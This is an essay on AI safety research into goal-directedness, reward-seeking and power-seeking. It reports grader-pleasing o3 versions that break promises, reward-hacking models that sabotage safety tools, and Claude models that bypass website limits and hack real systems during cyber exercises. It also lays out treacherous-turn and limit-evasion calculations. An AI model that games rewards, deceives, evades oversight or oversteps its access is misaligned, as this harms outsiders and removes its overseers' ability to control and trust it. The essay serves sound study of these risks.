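Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed Soares's post. He agreed that people who worry about AI and people who want to sell it are often looking at the same fact. The first group is relieved that language models don't seem to try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, while the second group sees a defect and is working to fix it. But he denied that anything in the post shows that disaster will follow, and gave three ways to avoid it:

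- **The AI also wants other things.** It could want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as many people do. If the desire for integrity is strong enough, it will win when the two conflict.
- **The AI wants the outcome in a way that doesn't extend to turning on people.** Byrnes thinks that the right kind of training could produce this in principle, but he is sceptical about doing it in practice.
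- **Nobody builds such an AI.** Developers could keep people involved in each decision, despite the economic pressure to remove them.

An example from the discussion shows how training might limit what an AI wants. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a reviewer rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Training on these ratings favours hours that look good to the reviewer. It doesn't directly favour any particular result in month six, because the ratings don't include that result.

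Training on the reviewer's short-term feedback could produce a less capable system than training on the final result, because the reviewer may fail to recognise some of the best steps. But training on final results would mean waiting six months for each score. Avoiding that wait gives developers some reason to use short-term feedback, even if safety concerns don't.

### The argument from sure losses

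The older coherence argument reaches a similar conclusion without saying anything about obstacles:

1. A very capable system won't let anyone lead it into a sure loss.
2. A system whose preferences break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can be led into a sure loss.
3. A very capable system will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. A system that maximises expected utility pursues outcomes.

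There are usually four conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the system either prefers one or values them equally. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out options so good or bad that no change in probability could compensate for them. Independence means that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the system prefers.

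A money pump is a series of trades that exploits a broken condition. The man who paid three pence to end up with a banana again broke transitivity. Breaking completeness leads to a subtler case. Suppose the booking model prefers to pay less for any given hotel but has no preference between a hotel by the conference and one by the sea, even if one of them is €10 cheaper. It doesn't value the two hotels equally, because then it would prefer the cheaper one.

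1. The model has booked the conference hotel for €300.
2. A travel agent offers to swap this for the sea hotel, also at €300. The model has no preference, so it may accept.
3. The agent then offers to swap the sea hotel for the conference hotel at €310. The model again has no preference, so it may accept.
4. The model is back in the conference hotel and has paid €10 more.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that a system can avoid this without completing its preferences. It only needs a rule never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up. The booking model gave up the conference hotel at €300, so it refuses the same hotel at €310. It keeps its money and still has no preference between the two hotels.

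No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to assign the sea hotel the same number as the conference hotel at both €300 and €310, even though those two prices need different numbers. The rule requires the model to remember what it has given up, and an agent could forget this during a long run. But the rule shows that avoiding sure losses doesn't require completeness, so the argument fails at its second step.

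Shah's objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, undermines the last step. Given both objections, little of the argument works as a proof. Neither objection affects Soares's argument, because he relies on what it takes to succeed in a surprising world, not on a theorem about preferences.

### Whether failures come from a wrong goal or from inconsistency

If a system that can finish long tasks wants something, its failures might show whether it wants the wrong thing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models the same task many times. A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal should keep failing in the same way, while an inconsistent model should fail differently each time.

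They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0%, if the model always fails in the same way, to 100%, if its failures are all inconsistent.

Suppose a program runs four checks on a finished database move and gives each one a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. The three invented models below all fail a quarter of the checks on average:

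| Model's results over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the date check and passes the others | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Always passes two checks, passes the other two half the time | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each check 75% of the time | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the last row, the average result on each check is 0.75, so bias² is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which is 75% of the total.

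Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. On one safety question about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

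Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

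Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance without changing bias, as expected from theory. If variance makes up 75% of the error in one attempt, it makes up only about 9% after averaging 32 attempts. An agent usually can't do this in the real world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to be cautious about this:

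- **Bias includes simple inability.** A model that never learned how to convert dates will fail the date check every time. It gets the same 0% as a model that deliberately corrupts the dates. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, since a good model will consistently give an answer that the key counts as wrong.
- **Variance can come from a steady tendency.** In the block-building experiments, models often measured each block only once. A model that always hurries will build a good tower when its single readings happen to be accurate and a bad one when they don't. Its errors look inconsistent, although it hurries every time.
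- **A share can rise while the danger falls, or the reverse.** On a single pass-or-fail check, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 50% to 90% also goes from 50% to 90% incoherent, even though it fails far less often. (This doesn't explain the results for long reasoning, because models were less accurate on those questions.)
- **The tasks had accurate scores.** Hägele and colleagues think their tasks rewarded what people wanted. They say that where training rewards the wrong thing, the bias this causes could come to dominate as models improve and their other errors disappear.

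They also argue that very few possible systems as complex as a language model would optimise for a fixed goal, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But very few of those systems would write grammatical English either, and training has produced some that do. Developers are also putting considerable effort into training agents to finish what they start.

The results are compatible with Soares's claim that long tasks require wanting, because he is describing systems that succeed, while Hägele and colleagues are describing how systems fail. Soares would expect a system that doesn't yet want anything very much to fail long tasks often by going in a different direction each time. The harder question is what a model wants once it stops doing this, and the answer depends a great deal on how accurate the scores in training are.

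### Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek reward

In his reply to Soares, Christiano suggested that a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. He expected this tendency to grow with models' general competence rather than specifically with their ability to do long tasks.

This is hard to test, because a model that wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, behaves just like a model that wants to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

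1. They described two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other world, the preferences are the other way round. Both styles work equally well.
2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. These describe what each party prefers, but not how AI models respond, because a model might simply copy that.
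3. They trained one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks. If each copy tends to use the style that its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

The prompt doesn't state the preferences, although doing so would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognise such a conflict as a test and choose whatever they think the tester wants to see. The two parties also need opposite preferences, because when early trials described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model could then write code the grader's way to please the user.

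To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader over other parties more strongly. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply more responsive to everything in the documents.

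The most striking result comes from a task where the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can complete the work only by breaking the promise. In this experiment, the documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
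|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the model believes the grader rewards completion, the odds of a broken promise are about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The early version broke its promise less often after either kind of training than before, so the documents seem to have made it more honest. The researchers suspect this happened because it read so much about honesty. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but the comparison between the two beliefs is still informative.

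The late version's dishonesty also looks systematic. If we count each broken promise as an error and treat every run as an attempt at the same task, its error-incoherence is 13% when it believes the grader rewards completion, compared with 60% for the early version. This fits the warning from Hägele and colleagues that consistent errors could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests to get higher scores. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat on particular tests seems to have made it more attentive to graders in general.

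These experiments support Soares's claim that a model may pursue something other than what its developers intended, but they are weaker evidence that long tasks caused this. Over the o3 run, the model received more reinforcement learning and presumably also became more capable, so the results can't show which change made it follow the grader. They fit Christiano's prediction at least as well as Soares's argument.

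The researchers also note that reward-seeking can depend on the situation, so a model might attend to graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release. The researchers also cannot rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

Wanting a high score is also different from wanting a lasting change in the world. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task, so it has little direct interest in what happens next year. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing only on this case, because several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for a further purpose, such as preventing developers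 from changing it. Both would follow the grader while it had power over them, but they might behave very differently afterwards.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A behaviour can spread during reinforcement learning because it is common to start with or because it earns more reward than the alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for one widely used training method:

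change in log-weight per batch = c × π × A

Here π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and c is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The higher a behaviour's log-weight, the more likely the model is to produce it. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains 0.02c in log-weight in a batch. One that appears in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.1c, five times as much. A very effective strategy can therefore spread slowly at first if very few attempts include it.

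The report's developers used how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much reward it earned, to predict how it would change during training. This worked better than using only how common it was. If the same holds for reward-seeking, developers could slow its spread by making it rarer before reinforcement learning starts, or by improving their graders so that it earns no extra reward.

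Strategies also differ in how many tasks they help with. Suppose a developer runs 12,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 12 kinds, the model can practise a trick that works on only one kind in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,200 kinds, that falls to 10. But working out what the grader checks can help with every task, so the model can practise it in all 12,000 attempts either way. More variety therefore makes narrow tricks harder to learn without making the general strategy harder.

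*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical model in which an AI approaches each attempt at a task either by reasoning about reward or by using skills specific to that task. The AI can improve at both, and some of what it learns on one task transfers to others. On a single task, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more effective or if the AI gets better at it faster. With many tasks, reward-seeking also benefits from transfer. It needs more kinds of task to become dominant if it is rarer at the start, but in these simulations enough variety could make up for a very low starting rate.

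This result depends on generous assumptions. Reward-seeking has to give better results on average at the start and transfer between tasks at least as well as other skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a system that reasons about reward, which is probably unrealistic. The post presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis and proposes experiments to test it.

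*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They note that most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and they want measurements that can test them. The link between variety and reward-seeking is one such argument.

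Even if variety favours general strategies, reward-seeking is only one of them. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. Working out what the user wants is similarly general, as are checking one's work and recovering from errors, the skills Soares thinks a system needs for long tasks. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would learn to please its grader rather than its user.

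The difference has to come from tasks where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, such as code that passes the tests without working. A model that seeks reward scores higher on those tasks. The two kinds of model can score equally well on all the others, so training on more tasks with accurate graders can't directly remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it.

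## The argument that goal-directedness makes advanced AI dangerous

A model that has learned to please its grader may be no more than a nuisance, if all it does is write bad code that somebody has to fix. Researchers who think that failures like this could one day cost people control of AI rely on four premises:

1. Advanced AI systems will plan towards outcomes over long spans of time.
2. Some of their goals will differ from what people intend.
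3. For many goals, it is useful to have resources, to keep running and to be free from correction.
4. A capable planner with enough affordances will find this out and act on it.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of an AI system. The argument depends on all four, because a system with a strange goal can't take control of anything if it can't plan, and an excellent planner has no reason to take control if its goals are exactly what people intend.

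*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives a recent version of this argument. Benton expects that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human, whose drives may diverge from those of their overseers and whose abilities nobody can effectively constrain.

The premise about long-range planning already has considerable evidence, since public models complete about half of METR's 27-hour tasks. Developers are deliberately trying to build both goal-directedness and the ability to finish long tasks, whether or not the second brings the first.

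### From a chess robot to six conditions

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would not need to be hostile to do these things, because being turned off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more.

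Omohundro expected most advanced systems to have such drives unless their designers counteracted them. His list also included improving oneself and protecting one's goals from change. He relied on the idea that a capable system will act as if it maximises expected utility, so his argument has the same weaknesses as the argument from sure losses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system may not have a goal people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals. Bostrom named five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring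 resources. If he is right, people can predict some of what a superintelligent system would do without knowing its final goal.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a goal-directed AI could cause a catastrophe. A system far ahead of all its rivals could take control, and until then it might cooperate because cooperation served its goal.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. That definition puts knowledge and planning under one word, and it hides the question of whether a system could have a lot of one and little of the other. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) separates them. It concerns systems with three properties:

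- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

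A chess engine, for example, plans but has no strategic awareness.

Carlsmith then gave a probability to each of six conditions, assuming that the ones above it in the table hold:

| Condition | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
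| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If one now treats the top two conditions as met and leaves the other four probabilities unchanged, the product is also about 10%. Those four figures are one person's judgments, and nobody can measure them directly, so the table is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

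### Goals that differ from what people intend

A goal is misspecified if the reward fails to capture what people want. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the system scored about 20% more than human players on average.

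An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so training didn't distinguish between them.

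The two failures need different fixes. A better scoring rule would have sent the boat round the course, but the rule in CoinRun was already correct, and the agent needed training levels with the coin in different places. To provide that variety, a developer has to anticipate what might change after training, which is easy for a coin's position but much harder for a model trained on thousands of kinds of task.

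Both failures can occur in the same language model. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on the tasks because the misspecified reward reinforced cheating. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. Developers have some influence over what else a model learns from a faulty reward. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating but developed far less of the other misbehavior.

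These cases, together with the versions of o3 that increasingly followed their grader, are strong evidence that some trained systems pursue things nobody intended. But the argument also depends on systems having goals that power would help them achieve. The boat's goal didn't extend beyond the lagoon, and the CoinRun agent had nothing to gain from money or from staying switched on.

### Why different goals can favour the same means

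Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). An invented example illustrates their reasoning. A household robot stands in a hallway with two doors. One leads to a cupboard where it switches off for good. The other leads to a landing with three more doors, each to a different room, and the robot will stay for ever in whichever room it picks.

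```
hallway ──┬── cupboard (off)
          └── landing ──┬── kitchen
                        ├── library
                        └── garden room
```

Suppose a goal is a ranking of the four final places. Of the 24 possible rankings, 6 put the cupboard first and 18 put one of the three rooms first. Going to the landing is therefore the best first move for 75% of goals, although none of these goals includes a preference for the landing or for staying on.

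The result doesn't depend on all 24 rankings being equally likely. Suppose a goal assigns a value of 10 to the cupboard, 6 to the kitchen, 3 to the library and 1 to the garden room. Swapping the cupboard's value with that of any other room produces a goal that favours the landing. The same is true of any goal that favours the cupboard, so every goal that favours switching off has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems with swaps like these, and by "most" goals they mean most of the versions that such swaps produce.

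They define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible goals. If each place has a random value between 0 and 1, the average for the cupboard is 0.5, because the robot has only one option there. The average for the landing is 0.75, because the robot can pick the best of three.

The same graph also applies to resources and correction. Suppose a key on the landing opens four more rooms. There are now eight final places, and for half of all goals, reaching the best one requires the key. Or suppose, in the original hallway, that the robot's owner offers to replace its goal with "go to the garden room". If the robot accepts, it will end up there, which is the best outcome under its current goal only if that goal already ranks the garden room first. This is true of 6 of the 24 possible rankings. Under the other 18, the robot does better by its current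 goal if it avoids the correction.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are about optimal policies and that learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also rely on counting possible goals, which doesn't show which goals training tends to produce.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned this counting in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He considered a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and found that, in a single choice between final outcomes, it is no more likely to choose one than another. If the robot faced four doors side by side, each door, including the cupboard's, would be best for a quarter of goals. The figure of 75% arises only because the robot gets a second choice on the landing.

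Gallow found that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that give it more options later. He found no general bias towards staying in existence, improving itself or acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

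The biases can also be small. If one option leaves open 1,100 outcomes and another leaves open 1,000, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best, only 52% of goals favour the first option. The bias against chance can be similarly modest. Suppose the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the library or step on a platform that sends it to one of two other rooms at random. If the rooms' values come from the same bell curve, the platform is the best choice for about 30% of goals, compared with about 35% for each of the others. The platform does slightly worse because its value is the average of two rooms' values, which is less likely to be very high than the value of a single room.

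A narrower claim survives. Developers train AI systems to run projects, write software and make money; they won't draw the systems' goals at random. Funds, access and time plainly help with those goals because of how the world works, which no theorem about random desires could establish or refute. A company credit card, for example, is useful for a trip to Lisbon or to Oslo. A planner also still has a reason to protect its current goal. But it doesn't follow that almost any goal leads to seeking power. The argument has to rely on goals that concern the outside world and that more resources would continue to help achieve.

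### When a planner would act on it

Even when power would help, getting it may not be worth the risk. Suppose the booking model completes 95% of trips when it respects the company's spending limit, and would complete 97% if it evaded the limit unnoticed. If anyone notices, they cancel the trip. If the chance of being noticed is d, the success rate with evasion is 0.97 × (1 − d), which is higher than 0.95 only if d is below about 2%.

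The calculation is very different for a system with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Suppose it expects €1 million if it follows the rules, €100 million if it gains control of the company's accounts, and nothing if it tries and fails. Trying has the higher expected return if the chance of success is more than 1%. Both systems reason in the same way, but the one with the limited goal has almost nothing to gain from taking control.

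In this calculation, behaviour could also change while the goal stays the same. If the booking model becomes skilful enough to reduce its chance of being noticed from 5% to 1%, it switches from respecting the limit to evading it. Bostrom called the extreme version a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it no longer needs to. A system's good behaviour at low ability is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how it would behave at high ability. All of this assumes that the system cares only about its task. As Byrnes pointed out in his reply to Soares, a system that also gave enough weight to honesty would respect the limit whatever its chance of being noticed.

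Knowledge makes such a calculation possible. A system can't plan around being switched off unless it knows that someone can switch it off, and it can't estimate d without knowing who reads the logs. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is mostly knowledge of this kind, and a language model learns much of the general part from its pretraining data, which includes many books and arguments about power, oversight and computer security.

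A system could have all of this knowledge without acting on it. It could explain why an AI might want to avoid correction, just as a historian can explain how a coup succeeded. To act, it would also need planning, execution, affordances and some outcome to pursue. Developers can intervene on each of these separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for instance, describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which limits the model's affordances without changing its knowledge.

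### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Several concern how strong and far-reaching a goal must be before it is dangerous.

One objection is that "goal-directed" covers too wide a range of systems. Companies have good reasons to want systems that get things done, but a system can do that with a mixture of habits and limited plans, without being close to a perfect utility maximiser. Economic pressure may therefore produce only agents that aren't goal-directed enough to be very dangerous. Carlsmith replies that people aren't perfect maximisers either, and they still seek power. Nobody has shown how much goal-directedness a dangerous system needs, or that commercial agents will stay below that level.

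Grace also argues that an AI's goals may be short-term. Somebody who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time on investments that would improve their chess later. Even for longer-term goals, taking over the world may be a poor way to achieve them. Grace would like some good romance, for example, but doubts that conquering the universe is the best way to find it.

This objection is right about most of what people now ask AI to do, and the calculation for the booking model supports it. But customers also want systems that can run a product line or a research programme for months, and those tasks involve longer-term goals. Even a short-term goal limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it, because a system can damage a lot of other people's property in a weekend.

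Her third objection is that an AI's values could be slightly off without causing disaster. Image generators learned from examples to draw human faces with noses in the right place, although nobody wrote down the rules, and human values might be learnable in a similar way. The usual reply is that a generator only has to produce typical faces, while a planner searches for outcomes that score unusually well. Small errors in the score matter most for unusual outcomes, as with the boat in the lagoon. How much they matter depends on how hard the system searches, so the disagreement again depends on how strongly goal-directed the system is.

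Grace's last objection is that the argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't share everyone's values, yet people haven't lost control of them. One answer is that corporations work at human speed and consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI system that still depended on people for its electricity, hardware and legal standing would face similar limits, so the comparison is somewhat reassuring while that dependence lasts.

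### What models have done so far

Evidence from real systems was scarce when Grace wrote. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases where Claude did things on real websites that it shouldn't have, such as submitting a sensitive form and accessing data that required a token or a fee. In most of the cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

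Four earlier incidents were much more serious. In each, a Claude model was attempting a cybersecurity exercise and had been told it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

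Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness was a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning meant interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

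The researchers then restarted the models partway through and changed the evidence in front of them:

- Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised where it was. In most of the reruns, though, it carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
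- Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

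The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw related behaviour in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off in these tests.

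The table sets the four cybersecurity incidents against the premises:

| Premise | Evidence from the incidents |
|---|---|
| Systems plan towards outcomes over long spans | Strong for spans of a day or so. Models pursued one target for up to 34 hours. |
| Some goals differ from what people intend | Mixed. The models pursued the goal they had been given, with far too little regard for harm. |
| Resources, continued operation and freedom from correction are useful | Partial. Mythos 5 looked for money and an online account because its next step required them. The investigators found no attempt to evade oversight. |
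| A capable planner acts on this | Only as far as the exercise required. The investigators found no goals beyond it, and some of the models tried to stop the task. |

The second row suggests that the argument may not need a hidden or alien goal, because the exercise was a goal people had intended. The harm came from a strong tendency to complete it combined with a weak tendency to stop, and someone who only wanted the exercise done would have wanted both. The incidents also show that a goal with limited scope can hurt outsiders.

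Other work provides evidence that models sometimes act on motives nobody gave them. Anthropic describes case studies in which a model works against its user's instructions for reasons of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Models altered records or hid a code change. The researchers look for such cases deliberately, to make abstract threats concrete, so the studies show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress against blackmail in the scenarios where it first found it.

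### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates as low the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models whose goals or behaviour differ from what people intend. Its reasons concern both what models can do and what goals they have. It considers it unlikely that models have strong covert abilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also judges that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

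METR tentatively agreed with the rating, but for a different reason. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to their training or the safeguards around them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to METR because of examples left out of the public version. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

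Jurkovic and colleagues give most weight to the word "capable" in the argument's last premise. They offer little assurance that the models' goals are what people intend.

The current limits on AI systems' capability may not last. Suppose that taking lasting control of something important would need 2,000 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person. On a curve where the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a system with a 27-hour horizon has about a 1.3% chance of finishing. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the chance rises to 46% after six more doublings, or about 22 months. This rough calculation extrapolates METR's curve far beyond its data. METR's tasks also have no opponents, whereas people who noticed an attempt to take control would resist it, and one failed attempt would put everyone on guard. However, developers run many copies of a model at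 once, which could make success more likely. Benton mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

AI could also speed up its own improvement. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

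### The dangers of a system that only knows

Goal-directedness is central to this argument because the argument is about losing control of AI systems. Whether it is central to the dangers of advanced AI in general depends on how much harm a system could do with knowledge alone.

A catastrophe doesn't require a goal-directed AI. The most serious possibility is misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon could ask a system for help and get correct answers. The system pursues no goal, and the person supplies the goal, the plan, the laboratory work and the materials. Such an attack could kill millions of people. Anthropic sets a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons separate from its treatment of misalignment.

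Bad advice is a more ordinary danger, but it can reach many people. If 10 million people ask a system about their medicines and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, 1,000 people get dangerous advice. They may all get the same wrong answer, whereas a thousand doctors would make different mistakes and some would catch each other's.

| | Misuse of knowledge | Bad advice | A goal-directed system that escapes control |
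|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the goal | A malicious person | A person who wants help | The system, or a person it no longer obeys |
| Who carries out the steps | People | People | The system |
| Response to a correction | The person may look for another source | None from the system | The system may work around it |
| Worst plausible harm | Millions of deaths | Widespread harm, usually spotted in time | Permanent loss of human control |

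The row on correction shows the main difference. If a system that only answers questions gives the wrong dose, a developer can fix the answer, and the system won't try to restore the old one. But a goal-directed system may treat a developer's restriction as another obstacle, as Claude did on several websites. Mistakes in a goal-directed system are harder to learn from because the system can react to the repair.

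Goal-directed systems also make misuse worse. A criminal who gets only knowledge from an AI system still has to do the difficult work, and many plots fail because the people involved lack the skill or patience. An obedient agent can do that work for them. The agent is doing what its user wants, so this danger exists even when nobody has lost control of it.

It is therefore fair to call goal-directedness central to loss of control, but too strong to call it central to catastrophic risk as a whole. Even loss of control can happen with little goal-directedness. If governments and companies came to follow a system's advice without checking it, its errors would shape their decisions, even if the system pursued no goals and accepted any correction.

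## Whether AI can be built to know without pursuing goals

If people are most likely to lose control of AI that pursues goals, developers could try to build AI that has extensive knowledge but doesn't pursue goals. It would answer questions about diseases, materials or databases, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Researchers disagree about how capable such a system could be and how long people would leave it unable to act.

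### Oracles, tools and agents

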